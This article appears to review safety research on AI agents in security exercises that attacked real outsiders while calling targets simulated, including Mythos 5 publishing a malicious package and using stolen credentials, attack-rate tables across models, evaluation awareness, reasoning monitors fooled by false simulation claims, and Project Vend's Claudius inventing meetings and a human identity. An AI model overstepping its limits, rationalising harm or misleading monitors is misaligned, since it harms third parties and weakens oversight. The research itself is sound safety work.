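| An internal research model | Tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica | It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most replays it carried on |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed that it was a permitted target | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it attack much less often |

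In Opus 4.7's exercise, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real company. The model correctly judged that the company was real but misjudged what it was allowed to do, so telling it that the company existed would not have helped.

Anthropic's first account of these cases, in July, was that its models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. The Mythos 5 case undermined this account the most. The model had published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Mythos 5 then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. In September, Anthropic withdrew its account and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude had said.

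Three findings changed the initial assessment. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possible harm more often but behaved much the same. Fresh copies of the model, shown single results from the incident without the history, were much more likely to recognise them as coming from real systems. And several times during the incident, when Mythos 5 saw a sign that the internet was real, it noted that its next step would work either way.

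### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that Mythos 5 sincerely mistook the maintainer for a simulated character, like a person who shoots someone with a gun they thought was a prop. If so, correcting that belief should have stopped the attack. AISI's experiment counts against this explanation more directly than against the others, because the model kept attacking in conditions where it said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed.

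A defender could reply that the model's answer to a question may not match what guides it during a task. One result gives this some support. When Järviniemi and colleagues interrupted the attack after each turn, with all 16 clarifications in the summary, Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more and more often as the attack went on. But it had not learned anything to justify the change. Another model, Opus 5, judged that the results of the commands counted against a link between the maintainer and the test in 18 of 25 runs, and supported a link in only one. If Mythos 5 did form a false belief during the attack, something other than the evidence caused it.

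AISI's explanation is motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches whichever conclusion allows it to continue. This accounts for the one-sided arguments and for why Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models, which is hard to attribute to a lack of ability. Anthropic calls much the same thing "biased reasoning".

However, motivated reasoning can't be the whole explanation. In the replays, the models explicitly considered harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. A model that doesn't consider whether it might hurt somebody has no need to justify doing so. Recklessness, which Anthropic lists as a separate fault, fits these runs better.

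The remaining explanation is that alignment training carried over to questions but not to long, difficult tasks. A model might learn to answer correctly when asked whether an attack is harmful, but still not apply that answer after hours of work on a network. This explanation fits the gap between the model's answers and actions very well, but so far it does little more than describe that gap. AISI had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model, and says its evidence about causes is indirect.

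AISI also suspects that training rewarded models for reasoning toward whatever conclusion helped them finish the task. Anthropic checked its training records and found such biased reasoning, but it did not increase as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly encourage it. Adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Training therefore seems to matter, but nobody has identified which part of it causes the problem.

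The last two explanations may well both be true. A sincere false belief would still have been a poor excuse, because under Horvitz's rule even a small chance that the maintainer was real should have been enough to stop an attack that could do serious harm.

The false statements about a simulation also misled some of the monitors Anthropic tested. Those that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed Mythos 5's attack on the software library, because the statements led them to classify it as harmless. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

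### Other models, and the limits of a replay

Mythos 5 was the worst case, but not the only one. In AISI's replay of the July incident, six of seven models often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

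Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 invented security challenges, each with a chance to attack an outsider. The last column gives the main reason stated in each model's reasoning when it did not attack.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
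| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that holds back mainly for practical reasons may attack when the obstacles are gone. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low, since it filled its context window before the end of 153 of its 200 runs.

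The newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, but AISI cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in such a test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer models did so much more often.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post about the company's safety documentation, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for how often later models' internal signals connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. This happened in 32% of test transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the models' behaviour, or even in which direction.

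A simulated test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra usually recognised that the results were fabricated, so it may behave differently when it believes the targets are real, although its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. When Anthropic recreated its own Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took harmful actions about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

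That 30% is also far above the 1% and 0.3% that the same two models scored in AISI's challenges, so the rates reflect the scenario as much as the model. None of them is a good estimate of how often an agent would attack someone in ordinary use. AISI still recommends that testers take an attack seriously even when the model's output describes the target as simulated, as Mythos 5's output did with a real person.

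### An agent that took itself for a person

An earlier experiment went wrong more innocently. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, describe letting a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work.

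At the end of March, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it responded with annoyance and threatened to find another supplier. It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, even though its system prompt stated explicitly that it was a digital agent.

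Claudius's mistake looks much more like a false belief than Mythos 5's does. Thinking it was a person didn't help it sell snacks, so there was no obvious motive. Its actions also matched what it said about itself. When employees told it that it couldn't wear clothes or deliver anything, it was alarmed by the confusion and tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security staff.

Claudius recovered because the date was 1 April. It recorded a meeting that never took place, in which security staff explained that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. Claudius passed this explanation on to the puzzled employees and went back to running the shop.
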